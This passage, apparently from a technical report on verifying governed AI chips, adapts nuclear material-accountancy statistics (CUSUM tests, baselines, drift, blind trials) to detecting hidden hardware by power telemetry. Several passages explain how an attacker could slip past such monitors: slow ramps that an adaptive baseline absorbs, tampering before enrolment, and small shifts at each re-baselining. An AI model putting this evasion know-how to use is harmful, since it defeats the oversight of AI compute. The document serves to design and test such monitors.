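For a governed chip, the clean start is a baseline measured while the chip is in trusted hands. A power sensor that reads 1% too high on a 600-watt chip is wrong by 6 watts, far more than the one-watt component in the earlier examples. If the same sensor measures the baseline before any tampering, the baseline contains the same 6-watt error, so the extra watt still shows up as a change. If the attacker tampers with the chip before the verifier measures the baseline, the extra watt is like a loss that began in period 1. The verifier could then find it only by comparing the chip with something outside the chip's own record, and would have to allow for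 the 6-watt error.

### What recalibration could do

The last column of the error table suggests that recalibrating before each balance would be a more direct remedy. The systematic error contributes 2.6 kilograms to each balance. If it stays the same, it adds up to 60 × 2.6, or about 154 kilograms, over 60 balances. If each recalibration replaces it with a new, independent error, the contributions partly cancel and the total is √60 × 2.6, or about 20 kilograms.

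Avenhaus and colleagues gave the resulting standard deviation, 20.8 kilograms, but did not calculate its effect on detection. Their formula gives the results below for a loss spread over all 60 periods. The middle row is an intermediate case calculated from the same data.

| Recalibration | Standard deviation of the total | Chance of detecting 50 kg | Chance of detecting 8 kg | Loss detected 95% of the time |
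|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 154 kg | 9% | 6% | 508 kg |
| After every ten balances | 63 kg | 20% | 6% | 208 kg |
| After every balance | 21 kg | 78% | 10% | 68 kg |

Recalibrating after every balance raises the chance of detecting the 50-kilogram loss from 9% to 78% with the same instrument and test. It also removes the need for a clean start, because the improvement applies to the overall balance.

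These figures are the best case, because they require the errors after each recalibration to be independent. If the operator always calibrates against the same reference solution, any error in that solution persists. If a tenth of the original systematic error survives in this way, the standard deviation of the total rises from 21 to 26 kilograms, and the chance of detecting a 50-kilogram loss falls from 78% to 61%. A chip verifier who always checked power sensors against the same trusted meter would have the same problem, so it would be better to rotate several meters with separate calibration histories.

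Even with frequent recalibration, the plant would detect an evenly spread loss of 8 kilograms only 10% of the time, which falls short of the IAEA's goal for a protracted loss. If the plant measured all its inputs and outputs perfectly, errors in the two inventory measurements would still limit the chance of detection to about 85%.

### Jones's paired tests

Barry Jones was a statistician at British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), which ran the reprocessing plants at Sellafield in England. His *Near Real Time Materials Accountancy at BNFL* calls near-real-time accountancy "vastly superior" to the conventional kind. Jones claims that it detects abrupt losses faster and with higher probability, and gives much greater control of protracted losses and systematic errors. Annibal reports that, in the worst case, Jones found carefully designed near-real-time tests only marginally inferior to a conventional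 balance and likely to raise an alarm much earlier.

The Karlsruhe results partly support Jones's conclusion. Checking the running total after every balance detects the 500-kilogram loss 90% of the time, compared with 94% for a single check at the end. That is a small drop in exchange for the chance of an early alarm. But the CUSUM on transformed balances does much worse, at 26%. Whether the conclusion holds therefore depends on which test the inspector uses and on how much of the measurement error persists.

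Jones proposed running two Page's tests on the transformed balances, one for abrupt losses and one for protracted losses. The first has a large reference value k and a small threshold h, so ordinary fluctuations don't trigger it but a single very high balance can. The second has a small k and a large h, so it slowly accumulates small excesses. Annibal describes k values of around 3 for an abrupt loss and around 0 for a protracted one, and says the pair generally performs well.

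On standardised balances, each test in such a pair might be set to give a false alarm once every 2,400 balances on average. The pair would then have at most about a 5% chance of giving at least one false alarm over 60 periods. The threshold would be about 0.34 for the test with k = 3 and about 10.3 for the test with k = 0.25.

| Effect of the loss on the standardised balances | Test with k = 3, h = 0.34 | Test with k = 0.25, h = 10.3 |
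|---|---|---|
| A single balance reaches 5 | Alarm at once | Total rises by 4.75, no alarm |
| Every balance rises by 0.5 on average | Alarm after more than 400 balances | Alarm after about 38 balances |

This is the same idea as running several CUSUMs designed for different shifts. It covers both fast and slow diversion. But as described above, if the transformation allows for a lasting systematic error, neither test will reliably detect a loss that has continued at a constant rate since the first balance.

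Avenhaus and colleagues recommended a different pair of tests, which covers that case better. One test uses the cumulative total of the MUFs, the other uses the transformed balances, and the permitted false alarms are divided between them. With 2.5% for each, the test on the cumulative total would still detect a loss of 500 kilograms about 90% of the time, and the CUSUM would keep most of its ability to detect losses that start later. The equivalent for a chip would be to run a CUSUM against the chip's own history and, separately, to compare its average power over the whole period with an independent standard.

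Tests with equal average run lengths can differ greatly in how likely they are to raise a false alarm early on. In an example that Annibal cites, two tests have an average run length of 100 balances. Over a campaign of 23 balances, the test on uncorrelated statistics has a 21% chance of a false alarm, while the test on the running total has a 74% chance.

### Losses in one tank or in many

Inspectors can also divide a plant into smaller areas and balance each one, which is why the title of Avenhaus and Jaech's paper mentions space as well as time. *Development of Pattern Recognition Options for Combining Safeguards Subsystems*, a Los Alamos presentation (Burr, Hamada and Skurikhin, 2012), tested this on a simulated plant with seven tanks. It combined ordinary material balances with *process monitoring*, which tracks each tank's contents every few minutes. For example, the contents of an idle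 tank should not change.

The table shows some of the results at a 5% false-alarm probability per 30-day period. The "large" loss from one tank is about 3% of the plutonium that passes through in that time. The loss from all the tanks is bigger, but the slides do not give its size.

| Data used in the test | Large loss from one tank | Very large loss from all tanks |
|---|---|---|
| That one tank while idle | 99% | 5% |
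| Three material balances for the whole area | 50% | 95% |
| Balances and process monitoring together | 85% | 32% |

A test applied to the tank where the loss occurs almost always detects it, but the test is useless if the diverter takes a little from everywhere. A test that combines all the data can detect both kinds of loss, but it is considerably less likely to detect either one than a test designed for that kind. The simulation included only measurement errors, not the normal variation in how a plant runs, so real detection rates would probably be lower.

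Burr and colleagues also point out that testing the overall balance works best only when the loss falls within one accounting period. In another simulation, the loss lasts for 12 consecutive balances, and the inspector tests the total for each accounting period of 12 balances. If the loss falls within one period, the inspector detects it 95% of the time. If it can start at any time, part of it may fall in the next period, and the detection rate drops to 75%. Page's test had a detection rate of about 79%, though this varied with the settings, according to the slides. A *scan test*, which searches the transformed balances for the most suspicious run, had a rate of 94%.

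All the tests on transformed balances need an accurate covariance matrix. Avenhaus and colleagues assumed that the inspector knew it exactly and left the effect of errors for later research. Burr and Hamada (2014) examined that effect using a joint CUSUM. Modest errors in the matrix did little harm on average across many idealised facilities, but they could still do harm at a particular one. This matters to an operator who has to answer the alarms at a single plant. Similarly, a fleet's average false-alarm rate can hide a few chips with bad baselines.

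A more basic limitation is that the Karlsruhe study assumes the operator's figures are genuine. An operator who diverted plutonium could hide the loss by reporting a slightly smaller input or a slightly larger closing inventory, and the MUF would look normal. The IAEA therefore makes some measurements of its own to check the operator's. A chip verifier would need a similar independent check on telemetry that passes through the operator's software.

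### Rokkasho and Miller's criticism

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made the best-known criticism of these methods in 1990. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, revisited it in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005). Lyman recounts that Miller considered Japan's Rokkasho plant, which was designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of fuel a year. A significant quantity of plutonium is about 0.1% of the plutonium that would pass through the plant each year, while the measurement error is about 1%.

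With one balance a year, the standard deviation of Rokkasho's MUF would be about 75 kilograms. Multiplying by 3.29 gives a detectable loss of 246 kilograms, or more than 30 significant quantities. A loss of 8 kilograms would trigger an alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if nothing were missing. The IAEA's advisers had recommended a detection probability of 90–95% with a false-alarm rate below 5%.

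Lyman suggests that people might now accept more false alarms, as they do at airport security, but Kuperman and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms have led operators to ignore detection systems or switch them off. Tolerating more false alarms would also do little to improve a single annual balance at Rokkasho. Raising the false-alarm probability from 5% to 20% would raise the chance of detecting an 8-kilogram loss from 6% to 23%, so an alarm would still be almost as likely with no plutonium missing as with 8 kilograms missing.

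The IAEA responded by adopting a looser goal, based on what measurements could detect. According to Lovett, that goal was 250 kilograms for a plant that reprocessed four tonnes of fuel a day. Measurements later improved, but in the mid-1980s the agency decided not to tighten the goal, because doing so would penalise operators for measuring well. The agency's 1991 criteria no longer mentioned the goal. Lyman thinks that removing it may have served to hide how poor the detection capability was. A regulator of AI chips could make the same mistake by defining tampering as whatever its monitor can find.

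Lovett shared Miller's low opinion of the safeguards then in use but thought better ones were feasible. Lovett estimated that conventional accountancy could reach an error of 0.3% and so detect a loss of about 75 kilograms. Physics and Society cites an estimate by Gupta and Bicking that near-real-time accountancy with the usual 1% error could provide credible assurance at 18 kilograms for a one-week balance and 24 kilograms over a year.

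The one-week estimate is close to the 13 kilograms from the Karlsruhe model. The one-year estimate is hard to reconcile with that model if the diverter starts at the first balance. The overall balance would detect an evenly spread loss of 24 kilograms only about 7% of the time, or 31% with recalibration after every balance. The one-year estimate is more plausible for a loss that follows a long period without losses.

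Miller also calculated that near-real-time accountancy with weekly inventories could detect an abrupt loss of one significant quantity at a large plant. But a full physical inventory itself takes about a week, so the plant would have to measure plutonium as it moved through the process, which is less accurate. Both Lyman and Kuperman et al. note that the expected error for a reprocessing balance was 1% in 2001, as it had been in 1990.

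Japanese and other researchers have used simulations to look for the best tests for such plants, and by 1995 had tried eight sequential tests on the balances expected from Rokkasho. In *Features of statistical tests adopted in the Near Real Time Accountancy system*, Nakahara, Kikuchi and colleagues simulated a large plant that turns plutonium into fuel. They expect transformed balances to be relatively sensitive to losses, because the transformation removes unknown bias. The Karlsruhe results support this for a loss that starts after the test has estimated the bias, but not for one present from the beginning.

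Lyman describes Rokkasho's safeguards as the state of the art, but had seen no report claiming that they met the IAEA's detection goals. Private communications suggested to Lyman that the IAEA was also unconvinced that they did. Outside readers cannot check those communications, so they are weak evidence, but the arithmetic of a 1% error does not depend on them. Lyman also quotes members of the team that developed the safeguards, who said that the most important factor in their success was full cooperation between the IAEA, the state and the operator, but an adversary would not offer that cooperation.

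### When the loss might be real

A MUF that grows slowly has been hard to explain at working plants. Lyman describes a fuel plant at Tokai where plutonium powder collected in the sealed boxes that held the equipment. By 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kilograms. The operator could measure the powder in place, but only with an uncertainty of about 15%, or 10 kilograms. Even if all the missing plutonium was in the boxes, these measurements could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity.

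The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the boxes open. The operator refused until an outside group made the discrepancy public, then spent $100 million on cleaning out the old boxes and installing new ones. In November 1996, more than two years after the disclosure, the operator announced that the MUF was below 10 kilograms. The plutonium had apparently been in the plant all along, but no statistical test on the balances could have established that.

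At Tokai's reprocessing plant, the difference between the plutonium that should have arrived and the amount measured there grew to 206 kilograms between 1977 and 2003, nearly 3% of all the plutonium the plant had processed. Japan later attributed 106 kilograms to liquid waste, 12 to discarded fuel cladding and 29 to radioactive decay, which left 59 unexplained. Lyman questions how these figures could be so precise, given how hard it is to measure plutonium in waste.

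Near-real-time accountancy was supposed to shorten such disputes, but Sellafield's Thorp plant was already using it when a leak there went unnoticed for months. *Strengthening Nuclear Security System Against Insider Theft of Nuclear Material* (Kikuchi, 2017) still called for a quantitative and timely way to detect protracted theft by insiders.

Because accountancy has these limits, the IAEA has come to rely more on seals and cameras. At some reprocessing plants, seals on the tanks of plutonium solution reveal unauthorised withdrawals, and cameras watch the spent fuel before it enters the process. Unlike a MUF, a broken seal is evidence that does not depend on measuring tonnes of plutonium to within a few kilograms. Kuperman and colleagues consider these measures useful but no substitute for better accounting, because they cannot cover the whole plant.

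## Drifting baselines and the smallest change that can be guaranteed

The nuclear calculations showed that a clean starting period can cancel a constant measurement error. For a governed chip, that period is *enrolment*, when the chip is still in trusted hands and the verifier measures its baseline. The chip may then run for five years or more, and its normal readings will change even if nobody tampers with it.

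### Why normal readings change

Transistors gradually slow down with use because electric charge gets trapped in their insulating layers, which raises the *threshold voltage* needed to switch them on. *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) puts the rise at close to 50 millivolts after about ten years. Speed falls roughly in proportion to the gap between the supply voltage and the threshold voltage, so a rise of 50 millivolts would slow a transistor with a half-volt gap by about 10%. *Aging-aware CPU Core Management for Embodied Carbon Amortization in Cloud LLM Inference* (2025) cites a worst-case speed loss of 30% over ten years for processors with 22-nanometre transistors.

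Measured ageing can be much slower. In *Switching Frequency as FPGA Monitor*, Lanzieri, Butkowski and colleagues (2024) studied 298 FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, that had spent seven years controlling the European XFEL particle accelerator. Each chip contained eight *ring oscillators*, loops of logic gates whose frequency falls as the transistors slow down. Over 280 days, the median frequency fell by 0.064%. At that rate, it would fall by less than 1% in ten years. But these were older 40-nanometre chips, and ageing is usually fastest at the start of a chip's life, so a new AI chip might age much faster.

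Ageing is also uneven, and *Asymmetric Transistor Aging Under Thermal Gradients* (2026) finds that temperature differences across a chip can make it substantially more so. Lanzieri and colleagues compared measurements from two maintenance shutdowns six months apart and found that a few oscillators had sped up, possibly because new firmware had moved busy circuits elsewhere and let the oscillators' transistors partly recover. Ageing also raises transistors' threshold voltage, which reduces leakage current. This may lower a chip's power draw and hide part of what an added component consumes.

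Cooling problems cause larger and faster changes. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's system for finding slow servers in AI training clusters. It lists dust, uneven airflow and worn fans among the causes, and gives readings from four GPUs. The two at 50 and 60 degrees Celsius ran at 1.93 gigahertz, the one at 69 degrees ran at 1.78, and the one at 77 degrees ran at 1.38. It also describes servers that drew 10–15% less power than the cluster average while reporting normal utilisation and clock speeds. On a 600-watt GPU, that would be a change of 60 to 90 watts with no attacker involved.

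Repairs also change the baseline. *Green500* (2026) reports a test that ran a demanding calculation 40 times on each server of a new H100 cluster. Healthy servers ran at a steady speed, but several others slowed sharply after two or three runs because of defective thermal pads, which carry heat away from the GPU. The vendor replaced the pads. On a governed chip, such a repair would make the old temperature baseline wrong and give someone a legitimate reason to take the hardware apart.

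Even moving a GPU within its server can change how hot it runs. *Generic and ML Workloads in an HPC Datacenter* (2024) studied 48 servers with four GPUs each and found that GPUs in one position ran about 9% hotter than those in another at the same power. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (2025) found that the rear GPUs in servers with Nvidia's H200 chips ran hotter and slowed down more often than those at the front. Both effects depend on how hard the GPUs are working, so running a new kind of AI model can change the temperature pattern inside an untouched server.

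A software update can change a reading without changing the hardware. Yang, Adámek and Armour tested the power readings of more than 70 Nvidia GPUs in *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023). On several models, older drivers reported average power over the previous second, version 530 reported it over a tenth of a second, and later versions went back to a full second. When the workload fluctuates, the shorter average increases the spread of the readings even if their mean stays the same. As calculated earlier, a 10% increase in the spread gives the fleet about twelve times as many false alarms.

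If a step in the residuals coincides with a change in the driver version, firmware version or serial number that Fleet Intelligence records, that change may explain the step. It doesn't rule out tampering, because an attacker could tamper with a chip on the day of a genuine update.

### Fixed and adaptive baselines

Gradual changes are harder to explain from a log. The verifier could keep the enrolment baseline permanently or use an *adaptive baseline* that follows recent readings. Zago and Capizzi, in *Cautious learning*, describe fixed and adaptive baselines as opposite ends of a trade-off between bias and variance. *Improved control chart performance using cautious parameter learning* (2022) notes that adapting to new data makes the estimates more precise, but if a change goes undetected, the new data include it.

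Both problems can be serious in the fleet of 100,000 chips. With independent hourly readings, k = 0.05, a threshold of 84 and an exact baseline, a shift of 0.1 took an average of 63 days to detect, and the fleet produced 880 false alarms a year.

Suppose first that the baseline is fixed, and that ageing and dust raise each chip's power reading by one watt a year, or 0.1 standard deviations. The mean residual passes k after six months, and from then on the total tends to rise. It reaches 84 after about eleven months, so nearly every chip raises a false alarm by the end of the first year or soon after. One watt a year is only an illustration. Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026) have tested three German computing clusters for more than a year, and *ClusterBench* lists how such readings change over a cluster's lifetime as an open question.

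Now suppose that the baseline adapts with a time constant of 30 days, or 720 hours. After each reading, the verifier updates it by the rule

new baseline = old baseline + (reading − old baseline) / 720.

If someone adds a component that causes a lasting shift of 0.1, the baseline gradually absorbs it. After t hours, the part that still appears in the residual is

0.1·e^(−t/720).

The CUSUM subtracts 0.05 from each residual, so its total tends to rise only while more than half of the shift remains. That lasts for 720·ln 2, or about 499 hours (21 days). By then the shift has added, on average,

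720 × 0.1 × (1 − ½) − 0.05 × 499 ≈ 36 − 25 = 11.

Random variation has only about a 1% chance of carrying the total the rest of the way to the threshold of 84. After 21 days the total tends to fall again, and the component becomes part of the monitor's baseline. An adaptive baseline also absorbs some of the noise, so the designer could lower the threshold somewhat without causing more false alarms. Even then, the verifier would miss most shifts of this size.

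A longer time constant lets more evidence accumulate, but the baseline then follows ageing less closely. If a reading rises steadily, the baseline lags behind it by the rate of rise multiplied by the time constant. The last column of the table gives the rate of rise at which this lag equals k, for a busy GPU with a normal spread of 10 watts.

| Time constant of the baseline | Most that a shift of 0.1 adds to the total, on average | Steady rise at which the lag equals k |
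|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3 | 26 watts a year |
| 30 days | 11 | 6 watts a year |
| 90 days | 33 | 2 watts a year |
| 1 year | 134 | 0.5 watts a year |

Ageing faster than the rate in the last column causes false alarms, and tampering slower than that rate does not make the total tend to rise. A shift of 0.1 adds 84 to the total on average only if the time constant is at least 228 days. But ageing of one watt a year pushes the total upwards unless the time constant is less than 183 days, so no adaptive baseline of this kind can meet both requirements.

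A patient attacker can exploit the lag. Suppose a component's power draw rises by three watts a year. With the 30-day baseline, the mean residual stays at about 0.025, half of k, and an alarm takes at least six years on average. By then the component is drawing 18 watts. If the chip did not age, a fixed baseline with the same threshold would raise an alarm after about five months, when the extra draw was a little over one watt.

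### Remedies

One improvement is to update the baseline only with older readings. *CautiousLearning* (Capizzi and Masarotto, 2019) provides free software for control charts with delayed updating. If the 30-day baseline left out the most recent 90 days, a shift of 0.1 would add an average of 108 to the total before the baseline began to absorb it and another 11 afterwards, which together are comfortably above 84. But the baseline would then lag about 120 days behind the chip's ageing. If ageing changed the readings by one watt a year, the baseline would be off by only a third of a watt, enough to raise the fleet's false alarms from 880 a year to tens of thousands.

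Predicting the ageing could remove most of this lag. Lanzieri and colleagues forecast the smoothed frequency of their oscillators 60 days ahead with errors of around 0.002%, compared with a change of 0.064% over the whole study. Adding temperatures and voltages to the models made the forecasts worse. A forecast still cannot distinguish ageing from gradual tampering that began before the forecast period, because it extends whatever trend is already in the data.

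It is better to keep the enrolment baseline permanently and add an adaptive one. A CUSUM that uses a seven-day baseline and is designed for a shift of 1 would detect a ten-watt component in about a day, and ordinary ageing would hardly affect it. To catch slow changes, the verifier could track how far a 30-day baseline had moved from the enrolment baseline. If readings are independent, the 30-day baseline has a random error of only about 0.3 watts, so the verifier could ask for an explanation whenever the difference exceeded, say, two watts. This limits how far an attacker can move the baseline, however slowly, but the limit has to allow for real ageing, and an attacker can use that allowance to hide a change.

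### A standard test workload

Running the same program at intervals removes one cause of drift, the changing mix of jobs. Every two weeks, Ujeniya and colleagues ran identical copies of each program for at least ten minutes and recorded performance, power, clock speed and temperature. Results for any one component varied by less than 1%, while supposedly identical components differed by up to 5%, so a chip's own history is a much better reference than the average of its peers. In two neighbouring servers, for example, one processor consistently drew more power and ran slightly slower than the other.

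The most repeatable result was GPU memory speed, which varied by less than 0.05%. But a hidden component that only drew power would probably not affect memory speed, and the GPU's power reading varied much more during the same test. A verifier would need to know how repeatable each measurement is before relying on a test workload to detect a particular kind of tampering.

If average power during the test were repeatable to within 2 watts, a one-watt component would shift each result by 0.5 times that variation. With one false alarm a year across the fleet and a test every two weeks, detection would take an average of 94 tests, or about three and a half years. Daily tests would cut this to about 115 days and use 0.7% of the chip's time. Hourly readings during normal work would take nearly the same time, 119 days, so test workloads are more useful for checking the baseline than for speeding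 up detection.

The test must run long enough to warm the hardware fully. The faulty thermal pads in *Green500* had no visible effect until the second or third run. Liu and colleagues found that an hour or two was enough to reveal persistent slowdowns. They save computing time by testing only after an anomaly or a repair, but this would work poorly for a verifier because a careful attacker tries not to cause anomalies. Testing at random times would make it harder for an attacker to switch off a component before a test.

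### Re-baselining after repairs and updates

The verifier sometimes has to change the baseline. For example, if a new driver calculates power differently, the old residuals are no longer meaningful. The safest procedure is to run the test workload immediately before and after the change, with an inspector or a trusted device watching, and adjust the baseline by the difference. If the cause is a driver update, the difference should be similar on all chips of the same model that run the same test. After a repair, the inspector should also check the hardware, because averages over other chips can't show what the technician did to this one.

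A replacement chip in Lanzieri and colleagues' study shows why automatic re-baselining is risky. Its frequency was 11.24% lower than that of the chip it replaced, over 200 times the typical change from six months of ageing. The check for unusual devices flagged it easily, but a monitor that learned a new baseline after every repair would have accepted it.

Each adjustment also has an error, and these errors can add up. Suppose the verifier can measure the effect of a driver update to within 0.3 watts, and the operator installs twelve updates a year. If the errors are random, they total about one watt after a year. But an attacker who added just under 0.3 watts at each update could gain almost 3.6 watts. Re-baselining a chip against its own recent readings carries the old errors forward, unlike recalibrating a nuclear plant's instruments against an independent standard. The verifier should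 therefore record every permitted adjustment and limit both the size of each one and their sum.

### What a designer can promise

Even with a perfect baseline, a monitor needs time to find a small shift. The earlier approximation for CUSUM's average delay was ln γ / (d²/2), where γ is the average run length to false alarm. The smallest shift that the monitor finds within T readings, on average, is therefore

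d ≈ √(2·ln γ / T).

Waiting four times as long halves the smallest detectable shift, d. But when damage accumulates, the attacker's total gain also matters. This is the shift multiplied by the time, d·T, which grows as the square root of T. Basseville and Nikiforov give the example of small sensor faults in a navigation system, which can add up to a serious error in an aircraft's estimated position.

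The table applies this to the fleet, using Siegmund's more accurate formula. It assumes independent hourly readings with a spread of 10 watts, and one false alarm a year across all 100,000 chips. Each row uses the best test settings for its shift. The last column allows for a baseline that may be wrong by up to 0.3 watts in either direction.

| Time available | Smallest extra power detected, exact baseline | Extra energy used in that time | Smallest extra power detected, baseline wrong by up to 0.3 W |
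|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.1 W | 1.5 kWh | 2.7 W |
| 3 months | 1.2 W | 2.5 kWh | 1.8 W |
| 1 year | 0.55 W | 4.8 kWh | 1.1 W |
| 4 years | 0.26 W | 9.0 kWh | 0.9 W |

The smallest shift that would be detected within a year on average is about 0.055 standard deviations, though some alarms would come later. For a 95% chance of an alarm within the year, the shift has to be about 0.08 standard deviations, or 0.8 watts.

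The 4.8 kilowatt-hours in the energy column would run one 700-watt GPU for about seven hours. Across 100,000 chips, that adds up to nearly 700,000 GPU-hours a year of undeclared computing. Pooling the chips' readings would easily reveal this if their errors were independent, but as calculated earlier, a small amount of shared noise can cancel most of the benefit of pooling.

The values in the last column cannot fall below a certain floor, however long the monitor runs. If the baseline may be 0.3 watts too low, the monitor has to treat an apparent excess of 0.3 watts as normal. If the baseline is instead 0.3 watts too high, a component that draws 0.6 watts will produce the same apparent excess. So no test can be guaranteed to detect a component that draws less than 0.6 watts. In general, if the baseline may be off by up to e in either direction, the floor is 2e.

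Yang and colleagues measured an error of this kind. On one GPU, averaging more repetitions reduced the scatter of the energy measurements to about 0.5%, but their mean stayed about 5% too low. Most of the cards they compared with an external meter had errors within ±5%. The errors were almost perfectly proportional to the power draw, so comparisons on a single card remained reliable. An enrolment baseline cancels this error if the error stays constant. If the sensor's calibration later changed by 0.1%, a 600-watt reading would move by 0.6 watts. Neither Yang's team nor Ujeniya's measured whether such changes occur over several years.

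Researchers who protect industrial control systems compare monitors by plotting the largest effect an attacker can have without detection against the average time between false alarms. The plot shows how well a monitor limits damage from an attacker who chooses a change that the monitor never detects, which average detection delay does not measure.

For the fleet with an exact, fixed baseline, allowing fewer false alarms raises the smallest detectable power draw only modestly. If the verifier tolerates 880 false alarms a year, a component that draws 0.35 watts takes a year to detect, on average. With one false alarm a year, the draw that takes a year to detect rises to 0.55 watts, and with one in ten years it rises to 0.6 watts. With the 30-day adaptive baseline, an attacker who increases the draw gradually could reach three watts after one year and 12 after four, with little risk of an alarm.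 A designer should therefore specify both the period and the size of the effect, and include gradual changes as well as sudden ones.

### Chips altered before enrolment

These figures hold only if the chip was genuine when the verifier measured its baseline. If someone had already added the one-watt component, the baseline would include it, and even a perfect sensor would find no change.

Comparing the chip with others of the same model helps only if the alteration is large. The 5% error in a power sensor amounts to 30 watts on a 600-watt GPU, thirty times the component's draw. Performance also varies among GPUs with identical specifications, by 8% on average and by up to 22% in the more than 18,800 hours of data that *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022) collected from five computing centres. According to *PAL* (2024), these differences persist over time, and temperature does not explain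 all of them. A consistently unusual GPU is therefore quite likely to reflect normal manufacturing variation.

The best protection is to enrol chips at the factory, before they reach anyone with a reason to alter them, and to seal them for transport. The verifier could also take apart a random sample of chips. If 1% of a large shipment had been altered, and inspection always revealed the alteration, examining 300 chips would give a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If only ten chips in 100,000 had been altered, the same inspection would have about a 3% chance.

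## Testing the monitor and answering its alarms

Most of the delays and false-alarm rates calculated so far assume independent readings, a known spread and an accurate baseline. None of these assumptions will hold exactly for real chips, so a verifier should measure a monitor's performance before relying on it. The verifier should also decide in advance how to respond to an alarm.

### Planting changes in clean data

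The easiest test uses existing telemetry. The verifier replays months of readings from untampered chips and counts the alarms, all of which are false. It then adds an artificial change of known size to copies of those records and measures how long the monitor takes to raise an alarm. The records should come from chips and months that the designer did not use to fit the baseline or set the threshold.

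In *Generic Quantitative Process Monitoring and Accountability Methodology for Fuel Cycle Facilities*, Cipiti, Severynse and colleagues (2015) followed a similar procedure on a simulated reprocessing plant. They ran the simulation without losses to set k and h for Page's test (CUSUM), then added losses. In one run, a diverter slowly drew solution from a tank for 3,000 hours, and a test on the tank's bulk contents raised an alarm after about 200 hours. In another, the diverter replaced plutonium solution with uranium solution. The bulk test didn't detect this, but a test on the plutonium itself raised an alarm after about 250 hours. Two runs of a simplified model can't establish a detection rate, but they show why a trial has to include every kind of attack the monitor is supposed to catch.

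Detection also depends on the shape of the change. The table shows tests of four artificial changes on the fleet monitor designed earlier for one false alarm a year among 100,000 chips (k = 0.05, h = 152). The tests assume independent hourly readings, a fixed and exact baseline, and a normal spread of 10 watts.

| Planted change | Mean time to an alarm |
|---|---|
| Step: one extra watt, always on | 119 days |
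| Ramp: extra power rises from zero by one watt a year | About a year |
| Intermittent: one extra watt in alternate hours | 2.7 years |
| Burst: one extra watt for 30 days, then nothing | Almost never an alarm |

A designer who published only the first row would mislead readers, even though the figure is correct. Chips vary a lot even within that row, and about one in 20 with the permanent component would go 200 days or more without an alarm.

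The verifier should add the change and its side effects to the raw readings, before the baseline processes them. An extra watt also warms the chip slightly, which raises the power predicted by the earlier formula and hides 14% of the shift. If the verifier adds a watt to the power reading but doesn't raise the temperature reading, the test will give a mean detection delay of 119 days, while a real component would take about 161 days to detect.

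For each type of change, the verifier should repeat the test at many thresholds and publish a curve of detection delay against false-alarm rate. A single delay figure is not very informative, because a designer can always shorten the delay by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms.

### Blind trials with altered hardware

Artificial changes to the readings can test the statistics, but they are based on a guess about how tampering affects the readings. The verifier has to alter some real chips to test that guess.

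*Demonstration of Near-Real-Time Accounting at the AGNS Barnwell Plant* (Cobb, Dayem and Baker, 1981) describes an equivalent test that nuclear engineers ran in 1980 at the Barnwell reprocessing plant in South Carolina. The plant circulated uranium solution through its plutonium purification equipment for a week at a time, and staff removed measured amounts, either secretly or openly. Everyone knew when the removals would happen in the third of the five runs, but the accounting staff did not know in the fourth.

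In one series of sudden removals from a storage tank, losses of 5.2 and 2.6 kilograms caused highly significant alarms, but losses of 1.2, 0.65 and 0.26 kilograms caused none. Slow removals showed up well on CUSUM charts, which revealed two of them in the unannounced run. In the final run, the analysts estimated that 24 kilograms had disappeared over 28 hours, and the plant's records later showed a removal of 21 kilograms over 25 hours.

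The charts for the unannounced run also showed a third loss, of uranium into the waste, which nobody had planted. A trial on AI chips would probably turn up genuine faults too, so its organisers would need to investigate alarms before counting them as false. Cobb and colleagues present only selected results and give no false-alarm rate, which five weeks of operation could hardly have established.

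A chip trial could use several hundred accelerators. One team would fit a small power-drawing component to 100 of them on random dates. It would open and reclose another 100 without adding anything, to check whether the monitor was detecting the component or just the disturbance to the cooling. The team running the monitor would set its thresholds beforehand and would not know which chips had been opened or altered. If the monitor caught all 100 altered chips within the promised time, the verifier could be 95% confident that it misses no more than 3% of such components.

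That result would apply only to the component tested, so the trial should also include a team of attackers who know the monitor's settings and can choose what to install, when to switch it on and how slowly to increase its power.

### What an alarm-free trial proves

If false alarms occur independently at an average rate of λ per chip-hour, the probability of seeing none in T chip-hours is e^(−λT). This falls to 5% when λT = ln 20, or about 3. After T chip-hours without a false alarm, a verifier can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is at most 3/T, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*.

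A trial needs three million chip-hours without a false alarm to show that a monitor gives at most one per million chip-hours. With 1,000 chips, that takes 3,000 hours, or about four months. Any false alarm makes the trial longer, as the table shows.

| False alarms during the trial | Chip-hours needed | Duration with 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 4 months |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 6½ months |
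| 2 | 6.3 million | 9 months |
| 5 | 10.5 million | 14 months |

A monitor that only just meets the target will probably fail the four-month trial, because it has a 95% chance of raising at least one false alarm. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about one false alarm per 28 million chip-hours.

The trial also needs a warm-up period. At the threshold for one false alarm per million chip-hours (h = 84), when a clean chip's total climbs from zero to the threshold by chance, the climb typically takes nearly two months. If every total starts at zero, the early weeks of the trial can hardly produce a false alarm, so they provide little evidence about the false-alarm rate. The verifier should run the monitor for two months before counting false alarms, or use older records to set the starting totals.

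A more serious problem is that a single cause can set off false alarms on many chips at once. A four-month trial might include only one summer and a few driver updates. The three million chip-hours without an alarm would then be poor evidence that the next update won't disturb every chip, because they include only a few independent trials of an update.

The target for the large fleet is much harder to prove. One false alarm a year across 100,000 chips is one per 877 million chip-hours. Demonstrating this directly would take about three years of running the whole fleet without an alarm, or 300 years with 1,000 chips, which is too long for a regulator to wait before approving a monitor.

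A verifier can check whether false alarms become rarer at the predicted rate as the threshold rises. In three million chip-hours with k = 0.05, Siegmund's formula predicts about 330 false alarms at a threshold of 38, 30 at 61 and three at 84. If the counts match, the verifier has more reason to trust the formula at 152. If they level off, something other than ordinary noise is causing the alarms, such as drift or a few bad baselines, and raising the threshold further may not help much.

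### Evidence from the field

None of the work described so far reports a field trial of sequential tamper detection on AI accelerators. A company may have run one privately, but there is no published false-alarm rate or detection delay to compare with the calculations above. The closest test is ByteDance's month-long trial of fault prediction on more than 10,000 GPUs.

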